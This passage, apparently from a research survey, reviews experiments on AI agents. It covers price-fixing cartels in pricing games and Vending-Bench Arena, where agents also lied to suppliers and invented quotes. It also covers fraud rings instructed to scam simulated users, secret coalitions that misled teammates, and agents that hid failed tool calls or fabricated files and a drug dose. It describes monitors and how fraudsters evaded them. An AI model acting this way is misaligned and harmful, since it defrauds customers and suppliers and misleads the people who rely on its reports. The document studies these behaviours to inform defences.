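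The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a rival's price 0.10 lower in one period predicted that the agent's own price would be only about 0.01 lower in the next. With the other prompt, the response was about 0.002. The direction fits reward and punishment, but such a small response would do little to deter a rival that could take many customers by undercutting.

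Fish and colleagues also told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, because theory predicts that impatient sellers compete harder. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. The test is less demanding than it appears, because a seller that values next period's profit at 95% of this period's also prefers to be paid sooner, and in the simple model two such sellers are easily patient enough to collude. Oddly, the new wording made the agents' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

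### More sellers and a mix of models

Two copies of the same model may coordinate unusually easily. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. With four sellers, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. If one seller alone cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50, its profit would increase by about 70%, so high prices should be harder to sustain. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods, again without messages. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the eleven combinations. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those periods.

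| Sellers | Profit (0% = competitive, 100% = monopoly) | Average price | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

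Prices can therefore be high even with four sellers, at least for some models. The GPT sellers earned low profits because their average price was well above the monopoly level and had driven customers away. Someone who looked only at profits could have mistaken this for competition that gave customers a good deal. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so market prices followed whichever seller had last changed its price.

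Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Profits in mixed markets averaged 31% of the way to the monopoly level, compared with 40% where all four sellers ran the same model, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one seller of each model came closest to competition, with half its runs ending near the competitive price. Lee tested seven mixtures with only 20 runs each, so most individual differences between them are too uncertain to rely on. *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment in which pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices, also found about as much collusion between different providers' models as between copies of one model.

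The opening price seems to have mattered more than the number of different models. In every run, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, both far above the monopoly price. Prices fell quickly for about 30 periods and then mostly stayed at the level they had reached. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. Sellers that charged slightly less therefore kept their advantage. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and earned noticeably more.

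This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. These sellers rarely retaliated, yet their rivals did not take full advantage of it. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit. A cartel that understood its market would not have chosen that price. The objection to Q-learning, that the algorithms had not discovered the benefits of undercutting, may therefore apply to language models too. Customers pay too much whichever explanation is right, but if prices are high only because the sellers have not discovered those benefits, they might collapse as soon as one seller used a model that explored more.

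### Sellers that can exchange messages

Anthropic's pricing game shows how much easier it is for sellers to settle on a common price when they can talk. In the first round, one agent told the others over the private channel that they all had the same wholesale cost of 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate who would cover which niches, which would have divided up the customers as well as fixing the price. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Investigators of human cartels hope to find written proposals like this one.

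After Anthropic removed the direct channels, the sellers kept matching prices to the penny on the public listings board, but this behavior is more ambiguous. Anthropic did not publish the price levels, the number of runs or the models used, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the sellers came to monopoly profits. The sellers also had equal wholesale costs, which gave them an obvious common price to aim for, whereas sellers with different costs would have had to negotiate one.

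Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to the agents' similarity, which removes the variety that competition depends on. But similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of one model may therefore be good at forming a cartel but also prone to abandoning it together.

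### Cartels and lies in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, comes closer to running an actual business. In the single-player version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent operates a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can message one another. Each agent has instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. The instructions don't call for collusion or lying, but they create an unusually strong incentive for both, and an agent could reasonably read them as permission.

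In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price cartel in the Arena. It competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and recruited all three, according to Claude World, a website about Claude. A cartel of models from three companies is further evidence that agents can collude without being identical copies.

The same model also lied to a supplier and obtained a 40% price reduction. It claimed to be a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm, but it had ordered from the firm's competitors. Inc. reports that it also told a supplier that other distributors were offering crisps for $0.50 to $0.80 a unit, a quote that Andon Labs found it had invented. Judged by its behaviour, the model committed fraud. Claude World reports signs that the model knew it was in a simulation. It may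 have treated the lies as moves in a game, which makes it harder to predict what it would do with a real supplier.

Later models behaved similarly, though they did not always keep to their agreements. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a market with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, once the others had agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. This is the tiny undercut described in the textbook model, and it saved customers only one cent compared with the agreed minimum.

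Claude Opus 5 was the least reliable partner. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it proposed or joined several schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT agent and one for Kimi. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, including proposals for price floors and for dividing up the products. Because the agent had already recognised the legal risk, an instruction that only reminded it of the law might not have stopped it.

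### How changes in training affected the cartels

Anderson reports that Anthropic traced some of this behaviour to two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and the other meant to make Claude resist exploitation by hostile agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the lies, cartels and threats then disappeared.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the earlier deception or attempts to gain power over competitors, but the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessor. When it refused, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences, which would be a weak safeguard if the agent did not expect to be caught.

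The improvement came at the expense of earnings, with Opus 4.8 making less money than earlier models in both the single-player and Arena versions. A post collected by Backlist cites the document Anthropic published with the model, which lists poor robustness against hostile agents among the model's weaknesses. If the same training teaches an agent both to resist dishonest suppliers and to be dishonest itself, developers will find it hard to teach the resistance without the dishonesty.

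Cartels soon reappeared with a newer Claude model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that the model planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. It also invented a cheaper quote when bargaining with a supplier. In the Arena, where it faced Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion, and Opus 4.8 went along with it. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* reports 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

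With so few runs, two models with the same underlying tendency would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and its predecessors is also not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in many ways besides the training that Anthropic removed. To isolate the effect of that training, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without it. The results do show that a company that tests one version of a model cannot assume the next will behave the same way.

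### Pricing software in real markets

Simulations show what pricing agents can do, but not whether real customers are paying more. The best-known field evidence concerns pricing software at German petrol stations, not language models. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. According to Lee's summary of the findings, in local markets with two stations, margins (the gap between the price of petrol and its cost) rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

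That contrast is some evidence against innocent explanations for the high margins. If the software had raised profits without collusion, for example by detecting when drivers were less sensitive to price, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. A rise in the cost of crude oil would not explain the pattern either, because margins already exclude the cost of the petrol.

Something other than collusion could still explain the higher margins. Two neighbouring stations may be more likely to adopt the software when their local market is changing, perhaps because a nearby competitor has closed, and that change could raise margins by itself. Inferring adoption from abrupt pricing changes also introduces mistakes, since a new manager might cause the same kind of change. Random mistakes would tend to make a real effect look smaller, but if new managers also raised margins, they could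 create an apparent effect that had nothing to do with software.

Differences in pricing speed can also raise prices, without any agreement between sellers or any scheme to punish cheats. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that when one seller adopts faster pricing technology than its rivals, prices go up for all of them. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if a fast rival will match it within minutes, so it has less reason to make one. On Amazon, where automatic repricing is widespread, Musolff (2022) found patterns of price changes consistent with tacit collusion.

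None of these studies measures how often language-model agents collude in real markets. Firms have only recently begun to use them for pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the companies that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing in general, though this may be because firms with growing markups had more money to spend on new software. A study like the one in Germany would need to compare markets where one competitor uses a language-model agent with markets where several do, and preferably record which model each of them runs.

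## Experiments with staged fraud rings and secret coalitions

The sellers in the pricing experiments had an incentive to collude, but nobody told them to. In other experiments, researchers have instructed agents to defraud or undermine those around them and measured the damage. These experiments show what agents will do on request, but not how often they misbehave in ordinary use. In a few cases, the researchers gave no such instruction and left agents with only an opportunity to collude, or a failure they might hide.

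### Ten fraudsters on a simulated social network

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a social network resembling X. In the standard version, 10 agents play a fraud ring and 100 play ordinary users, each with an age, a gender and a personality. All agents can post, comment, follow others and send private messages, and ordinary users can also transfer money. A recommendation system shows users recent posts that match their interests and come from accounts with many followers.

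The frauds come from a Stanford classification with 28 types in seven categories, including fake investments, fake jobs, bogus charities, invented debts and romance scams. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the scam posts, and each run starts with 140 of them. In a typical fraud, the fraudster attracts a victim with a public post, builds trust through private messages, and then asks for money.

The fraudsters were told in their prompt that they belonged to a malicious group and should get as many people as possible to transfer money. The prompt also described how the recommendation system worked, but it didn't specify tactics. The software also gave each fraudster a summary of the group's progress and its partners' latest reflections on what had worked. Ren and colleagues call the resulting collaboration spontaneous. The agents did choose how to divide the work, but they didn't have to find each other or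 decide to form a ring.

Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other 15 models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate among them, at 0.3%. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may refuse more often.

Ren and colleagues report the share of ordinary users who had lost money by the end, and the share of private conversations between a fraudster and a user that ended in successful fraud. The table gives both for eight of the models.

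| Fraudsters' model | Users defrauded | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning off) | 17% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |

More capable models generally did more harm, but o4-mini had the highest general capability score and defrauded only six users. Small differences between models mean little, because the figure for DeepSeek-V3 ranges from 11% to 18% across the paper's comparisons.

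DeepSeek-R1 was no more persuasive in private than the Claude models, but it reached far more people. Its agents wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o. These comments made the recommendation system treat their scam posts as recent again and keep showing them. Posting a lot was not enough by itself, since Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 but far fewer comments, and defrauded only 2% of users.

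Fraud succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 10.8% in conversations of five rounds to 60.2% in conversations of 40. Ren and colleagues suggest that long conversations wear down the victim's ability to recognise fraud, but the extra rounds also give the fraudster more chances to ask for money.

### How the fraudsters worked together

To measure the effect of collaboration, Ren and colleagues reran the DeepSeek-R1 ring but stopped its members from sharing information or coordinating in private. The share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of successful conversations fell from 60.2% to 35%. Coordination more than doubled the number of victims, though the ten fraudsters still did considerable harm when working separately.

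In one trace, a lead agent told accomplices to pose as relatives or officials to make a story more credible or urgent, and the accomplices suggested tactics of their own. Two or more DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters privately approached the same user in 41% of cases, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. This difference is weaker evidence that teamwork matters, because DeepSeek-R1 is also the more capable model.

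Collaboration often broke down. Ren and colleagues had another language model look for known types of failure in 20 to 33 samples of behaviour from each of five models. The most common failures were repeating steps, drifting away from the task and not noticing when to stop. GPT-4o repeated steps in 14 of 20 samples and Qwen-2.5-72B in 20 of 23, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 3 of 33.

Failures between partners were much rarer. Only Qwen-2.5-72B ignored what its partners told it, and it did so in 4 of 23 samples. No model withheld important information from its partners in more than 3 samples. The weaker rings seem to have failed through incompetence, whereas the vending-machine cartels failed because their members cheated one another. The fraudsters all had the same goal, so they had little reason to cheat each other.

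### Warnings, bans and shared information

Ren and colleagues tested three countermeasures, mainly on a ring that ran on DeepSeek-V3. They also tested two of the countermeasures on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off.

| Countermeasure | Users defrauded, DeepSeek-V3 | Successful conversations, DeepSeek-V3 | Users defrauded, Claude 3.7 | Successful conversations, Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
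| None | 15% | 45.8% | 10% | 52.9% |
| Warnings | 10% | 50.0% | 8% | 46.2% |
| Account bans | 3% | 6.7% | 2% | 16.7% |
| Information sharing by all users | 2% | 12.5% | – | – |

The warnings appeared on every scam post and in private chats with fraudsters, but only from halfway through the run. Earlier warnings might have protected more users. On the other hand, a real platform would first have to find the scam posts, which were already known in the simulation.

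Ren and colleagues interpret the rise in DeepSeek-V3's share of successful conversations from 45.8% to 50.0% as a sign that fraudsters can adapt to warnings. The evidence for this is thin, because a single extra success could produce that rise. Eleven successes in 24 conversations would give 45.8%, and twelve would give 50%.

A monitor running on DeepSeek-V3 read each account's public posts and comments, gave the account a risk score and banned it if the score was above a threshold. It caught 74.5% of the fraudsters that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. One that it missed posted mostly about art and charity and occasionally asked for help with a relative's rent. The monitor caught fewer of the remaining fraudsters when they could study what a banned partner had posted.

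The monitor banned no honest users in ten runs. If each run had the usual 100 honest users, the false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 wrongful bans on a platform with a million honest users.

Information sharing worked about as well as bans, and nearly as well when only half the users took part. But the prompt told these users to post warnings and alert others as soon as they spotted a fraud or fell for one, whereas people who have lost money to a scam may be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

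### Simulated victims and real ones

The ordinary users in these experiments ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, which is not a strong model. When Ren and colleagues gave them stronger models, the share defrauded by the same DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters fell from 11% to 4% with Qwen-2.5-72B and 1% with DeepSeek-V3. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the victims' model, and nobody has shown which of these models, if any, is as gullible as a person.

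Comparisons within the simulation, such as between runs with and without private coordination, are more informative than absolute rates like the 41% for DeepSeek-R1. The absolute rates do not predict what a ring could do to human users, who may be more suspicious than simulated users and whose banks can block a transfer. But the simulation could also understate the danger, because it did not let the fraudsters use outside tools or act beyond the platform.

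The ratio of fraudsters to users also affects the fraud rate. Ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and 7 of 500 (1.4%). Going from 100 to 200 users lowered the rate but raised the number of victims. When Ren and colleagues enlarged the simulation to 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, fraud spread more slowly at first but reached almost the same share of users by the end.

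### Measuring a coalition's harm by regret

A ring that attacks strangers is easier to recognise than a coalition inside a team, whose members also do useful work. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a coalition harms its team, using cooperative tasks with a joint score and a known best result. In one task, agents divide up software tickets; in another, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies; in a third, agents arrange meetings. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds and then commit to their choices.

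Suppose four agents each choose one of five jobs, worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 2 points. Agents that choose the same job earn nothing. The best possible total is 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34. Agents A and B form a coalition, take the two most valuable jobs and falsely tell the others that the 8-point job is taken. C takes the 7-point job and D the 2-point job, for a total of 28.

- The team's regret is 34 − 28 = 6.
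- An agent's own regret is what it could have gained by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. For A and B it is 0. C could have had 8 points instead of 7, so its regret is 1. D could have had 8 instead of 2, so its regret is 6.
- The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus that of the members: (1 + 6)/2 − 0 = 3.5.

Honest agents also make poor choices, so Nakamura and colleagues compare the result with the same team's score without a coalition. If an honest team usually scored 31, the coalition would account for only three of the six lost points.

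Regret measures the harm done by misdirecting the other agents, but it can miss favouritism that leaves the team's total score unchanged. If A and B privately reserved the two best jobs but left the 8-point and 7-point jobs for C and D, the team would still score 34 and every agent's regret would be 0.

A language model also reads the agents' messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues call collusion direct if it shows in both the messages and the choices, as it would for A and B. They call it attempted, or "collusion on paper", if the agents discuss a scheme but don't carry it out, and hidden if the choices favour the coalition but the messages look innocent. A pair labelled as hidden colluders may just have been lucky.

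Nakamura and colleagues set up a coalition of two Kimi K2 agents by telling them to maximise their joint reward in the ticket task, but the pair gained little, even when they chose first, with better tickets still available.

The damage also depended on which agents were in the coalition. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to harm the team even if they also hurt themselves. Honest teams had a regret of 0.04 to 0.09, where 0 is the best possible result. Regret was 0.16 to 0.30 when the coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies, and 0.07 to 0.20 when it consisted of ordinary departments. A company with limited resources for monitoring should therefore start with the agents that control what the others need.

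Colluders manipulated colleagues most reliably by presenting a poor choice as helpful advice. When they claimed authority or offered to trade favours, they sometimes did worse than without any persuasion, because both went for the same job.

### Private channels without instructions to collude

Nakamura and colleagues also removed the instruction to collude. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it the same way as the public one, and left the agents' task unchanged. They call any collusion that followed "unprompted". The term also holds in a stricter sense, because the agents were neither told to favour each other nor rewarded for it.

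Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average collusion rating of the messages by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). But the coalition's average advantage rose by only 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), so the channel may have had no effect on the agents' choices. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, which could easily happen by chance. When the pair was prompted to maximise its joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 models.

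Even the change in messages may partly reflect ordinary cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent privately claims a task that suits it, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The same message would be unobjectionable in the public channel. On one of the three rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so ordinary planning could account for much of the half-point increase. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra opportunity to talk.

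One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did behave differently when its agents had a private channel. Over 50 paired runs, the channel increased their advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers picked this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect, so the result needs repeating. Swarms that cheated on ordinary tasks offer clearer evidence of unprompted misconduct.

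Exposing the private messages sharply reduced collusion. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition planning on the public board. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Letting agents check facts also helped. In the meeting task, colluders falsely claimed that a colleague was unavailable, and other agents believed them in 8 of 40 cases. That number fell to zero when everyone could see the colleague's true availability.

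### Offers of an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose whether to use secret tools instead of assigning the tools to them. They had four agents play either a bluffing card game or a game in which players gather apples and keep a shared river clean. They offered one agent a secret channel or secret strategic hints to share with a partner of its choice, and told it that this would be unfair to the other players. That agent and its chosen partner could each refuse without penalty.

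Ten of the twelve models accepted the hints at least 98% of the time. They had an incentive to accept, because they were instructed to maximise survival and points. Removing those instructions made no difference to the eight open-weight models, but GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 14%.

Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, and their refusals depended on the wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 had also refused fair tools that were open to all players, so its earlier refusals don't show that it objected to unfairness. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer.

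Accepting a secret advantage in a game differs from betraying an employer, because bluffing is part of the card game and an agent could reasonably assume that the organiser's offer was within the rules. The effect of wording is more worrying for companies, because a real opportunity to collude is unlikely to be labelled unfair.

A single agent can block some alliances by refusing to join them. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted, but Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

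### Agents that hide their own failures

An agent can also deceive without a partner. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents hide failures from their users, as employees sometimes hide bad news from their managers. They call it upward deception when an agent's final report indicates success although the trace shows failure. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and made sure that something would go wrong, for example by breaking the tool that opens files.

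| Problem | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File would not open | Did not report it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacked the needed information | Did not report it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File would not open, but a similar one did | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
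| No download tool | Created a fake file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| File did not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| File did not exist online | Created a fake file | 45.0% | 0–70% |

Guo and colleagues counted a fake file as honest if it contained any hint that it was a placeholder. GPT-5 often wrote fake files but labelled them as placeholders, which helps explain why its deception rate was 0% when the file did not exist. OpenAI had taken specific measures against deception in GPT-5, but the model still failed to report 62.5% of the files that would not open. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

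The definition does not require the agent to know it has failed, so it also covers an agent that overlooked an error message. In some traces, however, an innocent explanation is unlikely. One agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose anyway.

Pressure to produce a complete answer incentivised part of this behaviour, although nobody asked the agents to lie and Guo and colleagues describe the behaviour as spontaneous. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left no obvious place to admit failure. Removing that requirement reduced unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

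Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped. The share of failures that went unreported fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM. A company could easily make both changes to its prompts, but even then a quarter or more of the failures would have gone unreported.

Each agent in these tests reported to a user, not to another agent. In the purchasing team, the buyer reports to the checker, which might be no better than a user at noticing a false report. If the database fails to respond and the buyer still writes "delivery confirmed", the checker needs to see the database's own reply, because the buyer's message would look the same if the chairs had arrived.

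## Experiments on how errors spread and why agents make the same mistakes

If the purchasing team's checker accepts the buyer's false "delivery confirmed", the payment agent will probably accept it too, and each repetition makes the claim look better supported. In error-injection experiments, researchers plant a falsehood and measure the share of the group that adopts it. Nobody asks the other agents to mislead anyone or rewards them for it, so these experiments study mistakes rather than fraud or collusion.

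Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. By this definition, a payment agent that sends the money has adopted the buyer's claim even though it doesn't mention the delivery. A checker that quotes the claim in order to reject it doesn't count as having adopted it.

### A formula for how an error spreads

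Xie and colleagues describe the spread of an error with a formula like those used for epidemics:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t.
- β is the probability that an agent holding the error passes it to a given reader in one round.
- δ is the probability that an agent drops the error in one round, because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks an outside source.
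- ∏ⱼ means multiplying together the terms for every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The result is the probability that none of them passes the error to agent i.

Suppose the buyer starts with a false delivery date, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. In a chain, the checker reads only the buyer's messages, and the payment agent reads only the checker's. In a full mesh, all three read one another's messages. The table gives each agent's probability of holding the error.

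| | Buyer | Checker | Payment agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, after one round | 90% | 50% | 0% | 47% |
| Chain, after two rounds | 81% | 68% | 25% | 58% |
| Mesh, after one round | 90% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Mesh, after two rounds | 85% | 74% | 74% | 78% |

In the mesh, the payment agent has a 50% chance of holding the error after one round. If it holds the error, it keeps it with probability 0.9, which contributes 45 percentage points to its chance of holding the error after the next round. If it does not yet hold the error, the buyer fails to pass it on with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the checker with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both fail with probability 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.41, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.59. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that the payment agent does not yet hold the error adds 29 percentage points, for a total of 74%.

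The formula counts the buyer and the checker as two separate influences, even if the checker only repeats what the buyer said. A careful payment agent would notice the repetition and give the checker's message little weight.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a small error to grow initially, βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius, a measure of how densely the agents are connected. In a full mesh, ρ equals the number of other agents each agent reads, so in the example βρ is 0.5 × 2 = 1, well above the δ of 0.1. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition implies that errors always die out. They eventually would, because no agent passes the error back to one that has dropped it. But a short task can end before then with the error still in the result, so the condition is a poor guide to whether a chain is safe.

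### How far planted errors travel

To fit the formula to real agents, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five and tracked it for five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each topology.

| Topology | β | δ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

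Agents in the mesh were the least likely to pick up the codeword from any one colleague, but each had four colleagues. If all four held the codeword, the fifth agent would pick it up in a given round with probability 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84%.

The formula fits these results closely, but the test was easy because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four points on each curve. The codeword was also meaningless, so the agents had no reason to reject it. In staged attacks that used false claims, the formula was typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword.

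In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested it in six frameworks, which are software kits for building agent teams. Every agent ended up adopting the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error.

However, the researchers had written the notice into the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. False claims that arrived as ordinary messages rarely reached the final result. The main exception was one framework's work on mathematics problems, where 47% of runs ended with the false claim. False claims succeeded far more often when the message used phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", with success rates of 85% to 100% in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

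Topology alone cannot explain these differences. CrewAI and another framework, LangGraph, both organise agents in a star, yet the same messages succeeded every time in LangGraph. But an agent's position within the star does matter. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the error started with the central agent, but only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph when it started with an ordinary worker. COLOSSEUM's hospital coalitions likewise did the most damage when they included the agent in charge of shared supplies.

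Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time because later work builds on them. When they intervened at step 2, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 at step 6. This is weak evidence, because an error left alone for longer will affect more work even if it is just as easy to correct.

One defence is a filter between the agents. The filter built by Xie and colleagues splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends false ones back to the agent that wrote them. In the mode that needs the least processing, it marks doubtful claims as unverified without checking them. This mode kept the planted claim out of the final result in 89% of runs, compared with 32% when agents simply reviewed their own messages before sending them. The strictest mode, which checks every doubtful claim,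 raised the figure to 94%, but each usable result required 2.7 times as much text processing. When the filter identified false claims but did not block them, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no defence.

The strict mode relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built for it. A company may have nothing similar for checking a supplier's delivery dates.

### When later agents correct mistakes

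Errors can also shrink as they pass through a group. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied false claims that models make on their own, and planted none in their main experiment. Two or three agents answered a question in turn, each with access to all the earlier answers. The questions covered ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The researchers split each answer into claims and used reference facts and a language model's judgement to score how poorly the claims were supported, from 0 to 1.

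In 250 runs with three agents, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Dividing the last score by the first gives an amplification factor of 0.64, where a factor below 1 means errors shrank. With two agents, the factor was 0.84.

The table shows what happened to individual claims when one agent handed its answer to the next.

| Outcome | Share of claims |
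|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in another way | 1.6% |

Part of the improvement came from deleting claims, which then couldn't count as false but may have been true and useful. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three answers. A single agent that looked up documents first scored higher, at 0.815. The paper elsewhere reports 0.798 for the same method, so small differences are weak evidence.

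The choice of models also contributed to the falling score. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 always answered first and, in teams of three, LLaMA-3-70B always answered last, so the score might have fallen simply because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. Jamshidi and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the order. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it answered first and 0.326 to 0.338 when it answered last. Reading earlier answers apparently helped it, but this improvement was only a little over half the drop in the main runs.

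These results don't contradict the spread of the outdated notice. A model has learned a lot about photosynthesis in training and can recognise another agent's mistake about it, but nothing in its training shows whether a company has moved its data. The buyer's "delivery confirmed" is more like the notice, because the model can't check it against its training.

### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

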